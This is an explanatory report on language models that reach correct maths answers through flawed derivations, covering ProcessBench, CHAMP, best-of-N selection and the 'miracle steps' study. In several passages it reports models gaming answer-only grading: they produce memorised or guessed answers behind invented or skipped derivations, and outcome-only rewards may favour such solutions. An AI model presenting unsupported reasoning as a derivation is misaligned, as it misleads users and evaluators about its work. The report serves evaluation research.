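| Flawed share, four models together (estimate) | 67% | 43% |

Without PaLM 2 Medium, the estimates for the three GPT models together are roughly 64% and 38%. Chance differences in which problems went to which model could move the estimates by five to seven points. Errors in grading the final answers add little uncertainty. GPT-4 graded the answers from one-sentence summaries, and when Mao and colleagues checked 500 examples by hand, the summaries and the grades were each right more than 97% of the time.

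The concepts and hints raised average answer accuracy by only about six points, but they doubled the number of sound solutions. Mao and colleagues report that they significantly improved the solution accuracy of every GPT model, even where answer accuracy hardly changed. Grading only final answers would have missed most of this benefit. A plausible explanation is that the models often guessed the right answer without the hint and could also derive it with the hint.

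### Questions that are easy to guess

Mao and colleagues share Wei and colleagues' concern about yes/no questions. One of the 42 such questions in CHAMP asks whether 4⁵⁴⁵ + 545⁴ is a prime number. It is not, but proving this takes a trick. With a = 545 and b = 4¹³⁶, the number equals a⁴ + 4b⁴, which factors into (a² + 2ab + 2b²)(a² − 2ab + 2b²). A model could instead make a false claim, such as that the number is divisible by 3 or that numbers this large are never prime, and still get full credit for answering "no".

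A simple calculation shows how much the format matters. Suppose a model derives the answer soundly on a fraction s of the problems and guesses on the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. Then:

flawed share = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If a model soundly solves 20% of the problems and guesses yes or no at random on the others, its answer accuracy is 60%, and 67% of its correct answers rest on flawed derivations. If the answers are harder to guess and a guess is right only 5% of the time, the model still soundly solves 20% of the problems, but its answer accuracy falls to 24% and the share of its correct answers that rest on flawed derivations falls to 17%.

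Yes/no questions can't account for all of CHAMP's flawed solutions, though. Given only the problem statement, the models gave an estimated 64 correct answers with flawed derivations, and even if all 42 yes/no questions were among them, about 20 would remain. Many of the other questions are also easy to guess. Mao and colleagues calculated the score of a program that always answers "no" to yes/no questions, 0 when asked for a number, "none" when asked to list solutions, and the sum of the variables when asked for a formula. It would get 33.0% of the answers right, more than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 Medium got from the problem statement alone.

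### Larger samples

Zheng and colleagues labelled 3,400 solutions, most of them to competition and olympiad problems, for ProcessBench, the largest of the later collections. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues checked solutions by hand on 100 problems from MATH, 100 from Omni-MATH and 90 from AIME. They found that pass@N is especially prone to crediting flawed solutions, as Lewkowycz and colleagues had suspected. For *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a language model first listed the ways in which flawed reasoning reached a correct answer, and human experts then reviewed 680 responses to 170 competition questions.

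## ProcessBench and its four difficulty levels

The earlier counts come from small samples and follow different rules, so it is hard to use them to compare easy benchmarks with hard ones. ProcessBench applies the same labelling procedure to 1,700 solutions with correct final answers, at four levels of difficulty from grade school to olympiad. Zheng and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, built it to test how well language models find the first error in a solution. The share of correct answers with flawed derivations at each level is a by-product of that work.

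### Choosing the solutions

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models from 2024 wrote the solutions, eight from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Meta's Llama family. They range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering.

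One of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also split the solutions into steps and compared their final answers with the reference answers. Mistakes in that comparison may have placed some solutions with wrong final answers in the answer-correct group. This could inflate the flawed share, because such solutions almost always contain an error. Zheng and colleagues give no error rate for the comparison.

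ProcessBench then sampled 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for the other three benchmarks. It spread the sample across models so that neither the weakest nor the strongest dominated. The share of flawed solutions in ProcessBench therefore describes a mixed pool of models and can't be read as the rate for any one of them.

The mix of models also changes from one benchmark to the next. For OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the researchers left out four models with low accuracy, which had generated 332 of the 1,000 MATH solutions. A bug in their code kept two other models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, out of the MATH part. Only six models appear in all four parts.

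### The definition of an error

Zheng and colleagues list four kinds of error:

- Mathematical errors: wrong calculations, wrong algebra or misapplied formulas.
- Logical errors: invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions or flawed reasoning.
- Conceptual errors: misunderstanding a mathematical concept or the problem itself.
- Completeness errors: leaving out a condition, constraint or justification that the solution needs to be valid.

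The example printed in ProcessBench contains an error that can be read as either logical or mathematical. The problem asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. Its third step then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two have opposite signs. This turns cos 208° into cos 28° and gives 28 instead of 152. The annotators marked the third step as the first error.

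The final answer here is also wrong, but the same error could have led to a correct one. If the problem had asked about cos 630°, the solution would have reduced it to cos 270° and then, by the false rule, to cos 90°. The answer of 90 would have been correct because both cosines are zero, and only someone who read the third step would have noticed the error.

Completeness errors are unjustified steps, so a solution can count as flawed without containing a false statement. DeepMind's annotators used a narrower definition of error and might have accepted such a solution.

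The four kinds of error are not meant to be exhaustive. Zheng and colleagues also encouraged the annotators to rely on their own expertise, and did not ask them to record the kind of each error, because they considered such sorting intractable. The labels therefore don't show how many flawed solutions contain something false and how many only lack an argument, which makes difficulty levels harder to compare. A grade-school word problem rarely needs justification beyond the arithmetic, while an olympiad problem often does, so missing arguments may account for part of the rise in flawed solutions with difficulty.

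### The flawed share at each level

| Part of ProcessBench | Answer-correct solutions | Labelled sound | Labelled flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 193 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 406 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 339 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 241 | 259 | 51.8% |

On Omni-MATH, annotators rejected the derivations behind more than half of the correct final answers. Sampling error is modest. For the three parts with 500 answer-correct solutions, the 95% confidence interval extends three or four percentage points either side of the share of rejected derivations, and the shares for successive parts differ by about five standard errors or more.

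Solution length explains little of the rise in the flawed share, although harder problems need longer solutions, which have more places to go wrong. Solutions labelled sound average 5.1 steps for GSM8K and 8.7 for OlympiadBench. If every step had the same chance of error as a GSM8K step, about 0.7%, a nine-step solution would be flawed only about 6% of the time. Omni-MATH also has a much higher flawed share than OlympiadBench, even though its sound solutions are shorter, at 7.4 steps on average.

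The changing mix of models doesn't explain the rise either. Dropping the weakest models from the two hardest parts should, if anything, have lowered the flawed shares there. Zheng and colleagues also plotted the flawed share for each model on MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Every model had a higher share on the harder problems, and none was notably worse than the others.

The second of those findings is weaker than it sounds. Eight models supplied the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers, which would be about 62 each if split evenly. With 62 solutions, the 95% confidence interval for the share with flawed derivations extends about 12 percentage points either side, so a model with a share of 45% would be hard to distinguish from one with 55%. An appendix lists how many of each model's solutions the annotators labelled sound or erroneous (31 and 131 for Llama-3.1-8B on Omni-MATH,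 for example). These counts don't give the flawed share among correct answers, because the erroneous solutions include those with wrong final answers.

A second annotation by an overlapping team at Alibaba used only one model. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) generated eight solutions per problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly selected some with correct final answers and had people check them. The share with flawed derivations was 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. The shares on the three harder benchmarks are five to eight points lower than in ProcessBench, possibly because this model specialises in mathematics, but the rise with difficulty is just as clear. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many solutions they checked or how well the annotators agreed,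 so their figures are better evidence for the trend than for any particular value.

### Whether the finding was new

Zheng and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to present evidence that "current" models make more errors behind correct answers when the problems are harder. The claim is defensible only if it is limited to current models, because Lewkowycz and colleagues had published a table for Minerva in 2022 in which the flawed share was under 5% at MATH's easiest level and 30% at its hardest.

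ProcessBench is far stronger evidence than the Minerva table. It has 521 flawed solutions with correct answers from twelve models, while the Minerva table has about a dozen flawed solutions from one model. The Minerva table's one advantage is that all its problems come from a single benchmark, whereas the four benchmarks in ProcessBench differ in topics, answer formats and the quality of their reference solutions as well as in difficulty. The two studies have different weaknesses but agree on the direction of the trend.

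### How often the annotators agreed

Three of up to five annotators had to give a solution the same label, which was either "no error" or the number of the first wrong step. The table shows how quickly the annotators agreed on labels for the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

| Part | Labelled sound: first three agreed | Labelled sound: needed all five | Labelled erroneous: first three agreed | Labelled erroneous: needed all five |
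|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 0.5% | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 5.9% | 52.8% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 6.2% | 47.8% | 26.6% |

Agreement fell as the problems got harder. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the solutions that ended up labelled sound but on only 47.8% of those that ended up labelled erroneous. Agreement on erroneous solutions is a stricter test, because annotators who all consider a solution flawed still count as disagreeing if they choose different steps as the first error. An eight-step solution has eight possible places for that error.

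The erroneous solutions also include those with wrong final answers, which make up 500 of the 759 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues give no separate figures for flawed solutions with correct answers. They also don't report how often annotators agreed on whether a solution had any flaw, the judgment that determines the flawed share, so there is no kappa to compare with DeepMind's 0.34.

All of these percentages exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded because no three annotators agreed on them. Across the whole benchmark, the first three annotators were unanimous on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions that remained. Including the discarded solutions, none of which had a unanimous first three, lowers that rate to about 46%, even though the annotators had doctoral-level mathematics and could see the reference solution.

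### What the discarded solutions could change

Let f be the published flawed share and d the fraction of answer-correct solutions that the researchers discarded. If all the discarded solutions were sound, the flawed share of the original sample would be as low as it could be, and if all of them were flawed it would be as high as it could be:

lowest share = (1 − d)f

highest share = (1 − d)f + d

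If the overall discard rate of 30% also applies to the answer-correct solutions from Omni-MATH, the 500 that remain came from an original sample of about 714, of which about 214 were discarded. Depending on how many of the discarded solutions were flawed, the total number of flawed solutions could be anywhere from 259 to 473, or about 36% to 66% of the original sample.

Zheng and colleagues don't report the discard rate for each part, or for right and wrong final answers separately, so 30% is an assumption. At 20% the range would be 41% to 61%, and at 40% it would be 31% to 71%. The rate was probably higher on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, since the annotators agreed less often on Omni-MATH. But it was probably lower for solutions with correct final answers, because many of those are sound and annotators agree more easily on sound ones.

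Applying 30% to the other parts gives ranges of 2% to 32% for GSM8K, 13% to 43% for MATH and 23% to 53% for OlympiadBench. The ranges for neighbouring levels overlap, so in principle the share could stay flat or even fall between, say, MATH and OlympiadBench once the discards are counted. But the highest possible value for GSM8K is below the lowest for Omni-MATH.

The true values are very unlikely to be near the bottom of these ranges, because most annotators found an error in each discarded solution. "No error" was one of the labels, so the researchers kept any solution that three annotators considered sound. If five annotators didn't produce three matching labels, at most two chose "no error" and at least three found an error, though not all at the same step. For example, ProcessBench discards a solution if two annotators object to step 3, two object to step 5, and one finds no error.

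If the researchers had asked the experts only whether each solution had a flaw and taken the majority answer, they would have counted every discarded solution as flawed. The share of flawed solutions would then be the highest possible, 66% for Omni-MATH if the discard rate was 30%. For the share to be 36%, at least three of five experts would have to be wrong about every discarded solution.

That doesn't make 66% the best estimate. Three readers who object to three different steps may be quibbling with a sound but badly written solution, and an error that only one reader finds at a given step is less convincing than one that three readers find independently. Still, discarding these solutions lowers the published flawed shares, probably at all four levels and probably more at the harder ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may belong to particularly challenging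 problems and that this could bias the selection of problems, but they don't discuss the effect on the flawed share.

### Automatic checkers on the same solutions

If the labelled flaws were mostly annotators' quirks, an automatic checker that never saw the labels would have little chance of landing on the same steps. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on the 521 flawed answer-correct solutions in ProcessBench. Their largest checker, a process reward model with 72 billion parameters, learned from examples that two automatic methods had labelled. It picked out the same first error as the annotators in 76.6% of the flawed MATH solutions, 62.7% of those from OlympiadBench and 64.5% of those from Omni-MATH. (On GSM8K it found two of the seven.)

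Multiplying these rates by the flawed shares gives the fraction of solutions with correct answers in which the annotators and the checker place the first error at the same step. By this stricter count, the fraction still rises with difficulty, from about 1% for GSM8K to 14% for MATH, 20% for OlympiadBench and 33% for Omni-MATH.

The remaining flaws may still be real. The checker located the first error in only 64.8% of all the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, most of which almost certainly contain an error because their final answer is wrong. It also flagged errors in about 21% of the Omni-MATH solutions that the annotators had labelled sound, so it is useful as a second check but can't settle whether a solution is sound.

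Its success rate was almost the same on flawed solutions with correct answers as on all flawed solutions. This is a little surprising, because the DeepMind researchers think flaws behind correct answers are subtler. The results for another checker, Skywork-PRM-7B, fit that view better. It located 43.8% of all first errors on MATH but only 26.6% of those in solutions with correct answers. A plausible reason is that it had partly learned to judge whether the answer looked right.

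Correct answers that rest on flawed steps also make a popular way of training such checkers less reliable. Human step labels are expensive, so researchers often have a model complete a partial solution several times and count the latest step as correct if any completion reaches the reference answer. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, relies on false steps seldom leading to correct answers, but on olympiad problems they often do.

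Zhang and colleagues trained one checker on about 860,000 solutions labelled by Monte Carlo estimation and another on about 264,000 human-labelled examples. They first used each checker to choose the best of eight solutions to a problem and graded the choice by its final answer. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the Monte Carlo checker scored 65.9% and the human-label checker 64.9%. They then tested both on ProcessBench, where a checker has to find the first error in a solution. The score runs up to 100 and balances accuracy on erroneous and sound solutions. The Monte Carlo checker scored 40.1 and the human-label checker 56.5. The one-point difference in the first test is small, but grading only final answers would have given no reason to prefer the checker that was much better at finding errors in derivations.

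### Possible errors in the labels

Zheng and colleagues warn that some of their labels may be wrong, particularly for olympiad problems. The figures are the same in the first version of the paper, from December 2024, and the version published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

Results from o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, provide a rough check on the annotators' labels. Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted 91.7% of the 241 Omni-MATH solutions that the annotators had labelled sound, so it flagged errors in about 20. If all of those flags were right, the flawed share on Omni-MATH would rise from 51.8% to about 56%. Some are surely mistaken, so the real correction from this source would be smaller.

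Human annotators have also missed flaws in solutions to other hard problems. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), researchers used language models to look for errors in proofs from the IMO-GradingBench collection, then reviewed by hand the cases in which a model rejected a proof that annotators had accepted. When the model was GPT-5 mini or stronger, most of these rejections identified a real, critical error that the annotators had overlooked. Smaller models raised many unwarranted objections. Because the review covered only proofs labelled correct, it could not find proofs that annotators had wrongly rejected.

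*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a re-examination of 200 solutions with step-by-step labels, of which 42 had been labelled valid and 158 invalid. Five of the 42 turned out to be invalid. One used a theorem that does not exist to get a probability of 1/2, although the official value is about 1/3. Another treated an upper bound as an exact value without saying so, and a third used circular reasoning.

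Five out of 42 is about 12%. If the same fraction of Omni-MATH's 241 sound solutions had a hidden flaw, its flawed share would be about 58%. ProcessBench accepted a solution as sound only after three matching labels, which should have caught some of these flaws, so 12% is more likely too high than too low for ProcessBench. A full correction would also subtract solutions that annotators wrongly marked as flawed, but neither re-examination gives a rate for that error.

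## Flawed solutions when many attempts are drawn

ProcessBench's annotators judged whatever solution a model wrote. Many published scores, however, come from systems that attempt each problem dozens or hundreds of times. For these systems, the share of correct answers with flawed derivations depends on both the model and how the system chooses among its attempts.

### Selecting for luck

In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes N solutions to a problem, a reward model scores each one without access to the reference answer, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. Pass@N instead measures performance as if someone with the answer key had chosen the solution.

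Suppose each attempt has a probability p of reaching the correct answer soundly and a probability q of reaching it through a flawed derivation. For N independent attempts:

chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ

chance of at least one sound solution = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a sound solution and a 1% chance of reaching the correct answer through a flawed derivation, half of the correct answers are flawed. But 256 attempts produce at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time and at least one sound solution 92.4% of the time, so pass@256 is a nearly accurate measure of whether the model can solve the problem. It is inaccurate mostly for problems that the model can't solve soundly at all, where an attempt can still match the correct answer by luck.

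If a system stops at the first matching answer, that answer rests on a flawed derivation with probability q/(p + q), however many attempts the system may make. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* argues more generally that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong solutions, as unit tests for code do, resampling cannot lower the probability that an accepted solution is wrong, which caps accuracy whatever the computing budget. A reward model can lower the probability of a flawed derivation if it gives sound solutions higher scores, as reranking did in the DeepMind study.

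On grade-school problems, few correct answers rest on flawed derivations, even when the model rarely answers correctly. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and examined 105 with correct answers to GSM8K problems. Three of the 105 belonged to a problem with a wrong reference answer. Of the other 102, six were flawed. Four of the 42 solutions to problems that the model solved at most a quarter of the time were flawed, compared with none of the 30 solutions to problems that it usually solved. On MATH, by contrast, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that roughly 30% of solutions were flawed when the correct answer appeared only once in 256 attempts.

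The math problem whose reference answer is wrong shows how pass@N can reward mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter model sometimes made the error needed to match the reference answer. The 70-billion-parameter model never did in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem in the sample for which it got no credit.

### Best-of-N on competition problems

Wang and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to harder problems and had people read the chosen solutions. They tested three of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion. The problems were 100 from MATH, 100 from the part of Omni-MATH that can be graded by fixed rules, and all 90 from the 2022 to 2024 AIME contests. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model scored whole solutions, with N up to 256.

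The annotators looked for four classes of flaw:

- Jump in reasoning: the solution leaves out essential steps or calculations.
- Logical error: it misapplies a theorem, contradicts itself, or relies on an unjustified assumption or a condition that the problem does not contain.
- Calculation error: it makes a mistake in arithmetic or algebra, which another mistake may cancel.
- Conceptual error: it misinterprets a theorem, a concept or the problem.

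Graders could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the final answer. They also accepted solutions in which the model corrected its own mistake.

One flawed solution answers a 2022 AIME problem about pairs of equally large subsets of {1, 2, …, n}. Sₙ is the sum of the sizes of the overlaps across all such pairs. The task is to write S₂₀₂₂/S₂₀₂₁ as a fraction p/q in lowest terms and find the remainder when p + q is divided by 1,000. The model describes seven steps, including deriving and simplifying a formula, but never writes a formula down, then gives the correct answer, 245. A blind guess from 0 to 999 would have a one in a thousand chance of being right. The model more likely memorised the answer, which had been public for about two years when these models came out.

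Another problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The model assumes f(0) = 1, f(½) = −1 and f(1) = 1, solves for the coefficients 8, −8 and 1, and correctly answers 17. It confirms that this quadratic stays within the limits, but doesn't show that no other quadratic gives a larger sum. A short argument would have shown this, since a = 2f(0) − 4f(½) + 2f(1) means that |a| is at most 8, and similar reasoning shows that |b| is at most 8 and |c| is at most 1.

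The example of a calculation error is harder to reconcile with the rule about minor errors. The solution needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The sum is about 3.85, and the model calculates 3.32, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. An annotator following the rule could reasonably have disregarded the error. Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between annotators, so it is unclear how consistently the annotators applied the rule.

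### More attempts, same problem

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, answer accuracy and solution accuracy both generally rose with the number of attempts, N, but a gap remained between them at every N because some correct answers still rested on flawed solutions. This was true of best-of-N, of a weighted vote similar to DeepMind's reranking, and of two search methods in which a process reward model guides the solution step by step.

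Pass@N exaggerated the benefit of more attempts. On AIME, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had much higher answer accuracy under pass@N than under best-of-N, but the gap shrank considerably once Wang and colleagues excluded flawed solutions. Researchers often treat this gap as the improvement that a perfect reward model would bring, and on these problems much of that improvement would have come from flawed solutions.

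The flawed share rose with difficulty here too. For the same model at N = 256, it was much higher on Omni-MATH than on AIME. Length doesn't explain this, since flawed solutions were shorter on average on Omni-MATH than on AIME. Within each benchmark, though, flawed solutions were longer than the average answer-correct solution, by 63% on MATH, 20% on AIME and 45% on Omni-MATH. This could be because longer derivations have more room for error, or just because harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more errors.

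Larger models did not reliably produce sounder solutions. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower flawed share than Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model almost 50 times as large. The annotators found that the Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors more often. A model trained mainly on mathematics was probably trained on far more worked solutions and learned to write out its steps, even if it can't solve many of the problems. The reward model may also have helped Qwen, because a reward model from the same family may be better at telling good Qwen solutions from bad ones. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with a different reward model.

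On AIME's 90 problems with best-of-256, the standard version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 25 answers right (27.8%), and 4 of those 25 solutions (16.0%) were flawed. Oat-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer alone, got 27 right (30.0%), but 7 of those 27 solutions (25.9%) were flawed. The standard version therefore solved more problems soundly, 21 to Oat-Zero's 20. These differences are only a few solutions, so they don't show that rewarding final answers raises the share of flawed solutions, though that would be a natural result of a reward that ignores the steps.

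None of these models is a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues ran one small check on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, using a weighted vote over 64 attempts at each AIME problem. The model's output has a thinking part and a tidier answer part, and the annotators judged only the answer part. Of 69 solutions with correct final answers, two had an error in the answer part, although the thinking part was correct in both.

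Two out of 69 is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 10%. But many of the answer parts left out so much that the annotators had trouble verifying them. Wang and colleagues list missing steps as their first class of flaw, so applying their list strictly would have given a much higher share. The 3% is best read as the share with a visible false step.

### Six patterns in one model's solutions

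In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues studied how flawed reasoning can lead to correct answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They took four solutions to each of 170 questions: 50 from MATH, 50 from OlympiadBench, 40 from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 30 from AIME 2024.

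Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first read the 680 solutions and drew up a provisional list of patterns. Four PhD students then judged the solutions and assigned each flawed one to a pattern or to "Other", with an explanation. They could use a search engine and language models. They dropped four questions that were too hard or unclear for them and a fifth that needed a missing diagram. Starting from Gemini's list saved work but may have led the students to see the patterns already on it.

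| Pattern | How the flawed solution reaches the answer | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | It divides by x, say, without checking that x is not zero, but the true solution happens to be unaffected. | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An unsound method happens to give the right number. | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | It tests a few cases and claims a rule for all of them. | 21 |
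| Miracle steps | After confused or invalid steps, the correct expression suddenly appears without a derivation. | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | It assumes, for example, that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area. | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | It makes an error that does not reach the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\|. | 15 |

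Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Wang and colleagues' annotators might have ignored many of the 15 irrelevant errors and perhaps some of the 34 neglected preconditions. These two categories make up over a third of the 131 entries.

Some flawed solutions match the correct answer only because of the contest's answer format. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so when the solution to a problem is a fraction m/n, contestants often have to submit m + n. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the correct probability is 7/22 and the flawed method gives 9/20, but m + n is 29 for both.

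In another case, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model should undo all three operations six times, but it counts each operation as a whole application, so it undoes the process only twice. Its answer, (−7, −1), is correct because applying the process twice returns any point to its original position, which the model never mentions. With three applications, the same mistake would lead the model to undo the process only once, and its answer would again be correct by luck.

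### A functional equation solved by guessing

One example in Mang and colleagues' paper combines three patterns. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g from the positive integers to themselves that satisfy a certain equation for every n. On the left side is the sum of f^{g(n)+1}(n) and g^{f(n)}(n), where f^k means f applied k times, and on the right side is f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

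The model first tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n. At n = 1 the equation becomes 2 = 1, so it rejects this pair. It then tries f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, gets 4 = 2, and rejects that too. Next it proposes the correct pair, f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, with no explanation. The annotators called this a miracle step. Guessing is a legitimate way to find a candidate, but the solution then has to show that the candidate works and that no other pair does.

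The model declares the pair a solution after checking only n = 1, where both sides equal 2. This is an inductive overgeneralisation. A general check would have taken one line, since both sides equal n + 1 for every n.

The hard part is proving that there are no other solutions. The model's proof assumes that another solution exists but covers only the case where g(n) is always 1. The equation reduces correctly to f²(n) + 1 = f(n+1), where f²(n) means f(f(n)). The proof then substitutes f(n) = n but treats f²(n) as the square of n. This gives n² + 1 = n + 1, which is false for most n, and the proof concludes that the model's own pair is the only solution.

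Mang and colleagues class this last mistake as irrelevant to the outcome, but it is more serious than that. f(n) = n with g(n) = 1 is the pair the model has just proposed, so the calculation would disprove the final answer if it were right. A grading program still gives the solution full credit.

### Flawed shares from the human labels

Mang and colleagues also trained a second version of the model, whose reward came from scoring the whole derivation against a list of criteria written for each problem. To test Gemini as a judge, they compared its verdicts with human labels on answer-correct solutions from both versions. The human labels give these flawed shares for the two versions together:

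| Benchmark | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 272 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 42 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 129 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 112 | 124 | 53% |

MATH is clearly lower than the rest. The order of AIME and AMC is uncertain because there are only 71 AIME solutions, and up to eight of them answer the same question.

The annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions (38%) from the version trained on final answers alone and in 153 of 457 (33%) from the version trained on the criteria, a difference small enough to be chance. With four attempts per question each, the second version produced 304 sound solutions and the first produced 251. Rewarding the derivation thus seems to have made the model better at solving problems, but its correct answers were only slightly more trustworthy, if at all.

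### Answers the model may have remembered

A model that already knows an answer can reach it through any derivation. To test for such prior knowledge, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely responses. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw.

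This fits the idea that a model that can't derive an answer gives one it memorized in training. But Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only a correlation, and easily guessed answers could produce the same pattern. The group with miracle steps is also small, so part of the 20-point difference may be due to chance.

### Standard and verified pass@1024

Checking 1,024 solutions per problem by hand is impractical, so Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the derivations. In their *verified* pass@N, a problem counts only if at least one attempt has both a correct final answer and a derivation that Gemini accepts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the version trained on final answers had a standard pass@1024 of 57.9% and a verified pass@1024 of 26.7%. The 31.2-point gap means that on about nine problems the model found the correct answer but never with a derivation that Gemini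 accepted. The verified score stopped rising at around 64 attempts, while the standard score kept rising.

For the version trained on the criteria, the standard score was 83.9% and the verified score 62.6%, leaving a smaller gap of 21.3 points.

These figures depend on how accurately Gemini identifies flawed solutions. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-4o and several open models were poor at spotting flawed solutions with correct answers. Gemini did much better when compared with human labels. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people had called flawed, but also 93 of the 555 that they had called sound. Almost a quarter of its flags were therefore on solutions that people had accepted, which is hard to reconcile with Mang and colleagues' statement that it makes very few spurious accusations.

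The two kinds of mistake push verified pass@1024 in opposite directions. Wrongly rejecting one sound solution in six can lower the score if a problem has only one or two sound solutions, but makes little difference if it has many. Wrongly accepting even 3% of flawed solutions can raise the score, because a problem may have a great many of them. If a model produces 100 flawed solutions with the correct answer and Gemini's misses are independent, Gemini will accept at least one 95% of the time. The misses probably aren't independent, which would make the real effect smaller, but drawing more attempts can still inflate a verified score.

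*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a smaller check by hand, which covered every answer-correct solution to the AIME 2024 problems with average accuracy below 5%. A base model reached the correct answer on seven of these problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case with skipped steps, it had at least one sound solution on five of the other six. A version trained by reinforcement learning had at least one on four out of six. These dozen results can't settle much, and Gemini might have rejected a solution for skipped steps alone, but they suggest that even when a model rarely reaches the correct answer, at least one of its attempts often has a sound derivation.

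Some researchers now check the reasoning as part of their scoring. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) does this for AIME problems where no more than 32 of 1,024 attempts have the correct answer, because flawed solutions are most likely to decide the score on those problems. GPT-5 compares the reasoning with several human-written solutions, and the researchers discard any attempt it rejects.

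### Leading models on 32 selected questions

Mang and colleagues also tested whether much stronger models make the same mistakes. They selected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with a flawed derivation. Four leading models of 2025 each answered every question once, and people judged the solutions. The table's confidence intervals and two accuracy columns are calculated from the published counts.

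| Model | Answer accuracy | Solution accuracy | Flawed among correct answers | Flawed share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 91% | 78% | 4 of 29 | 14% | 4% to 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 59% | 8 of 27 | 30% | 14% to 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 thinking | 81% | 47% | 11 of 26 | 42% | 23% to 63% |
| o4-mini | 78% | 41% | 12 of 25 | 48% | 28% to 69% |

The gap between the best and worst models is only four questions on answer accuracy, but 12 on solution accuracy. Chance would rarely produce a gap in flawed share as large as the one between GPT-5-thinking and o4-mini, but the samples are too small to rank neighbouring models.

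These shares come only from questions that a weak model had already answered correctly through bad reasoning. Such questions are more likely to have a tempting shortcut or an answer that is easy to guess or remember, so the flawed shares would probably be lower on an ordinary sample from the same benchmarks. The shares also provide little evidence about harder problems, because the set includes only questions that a 4-billion-parameter model could get right.

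The published examples range from serious errors to omissions that a lenient reader might forgive. One problem is to find the units digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangular array with 1 at both ends of each row and every other entry 1 more than the sum of the two above it. Gemini and Claude found that the sums of rows 1 and 21 have the same units digit and claimed, without proof, that the digits repeat from there. The claim is true and takes only a sentence or two to prove, since the sum of row n is twice the previous sum plus n − 2, so its units digit depends only on the previous units digit and the last digit of n.

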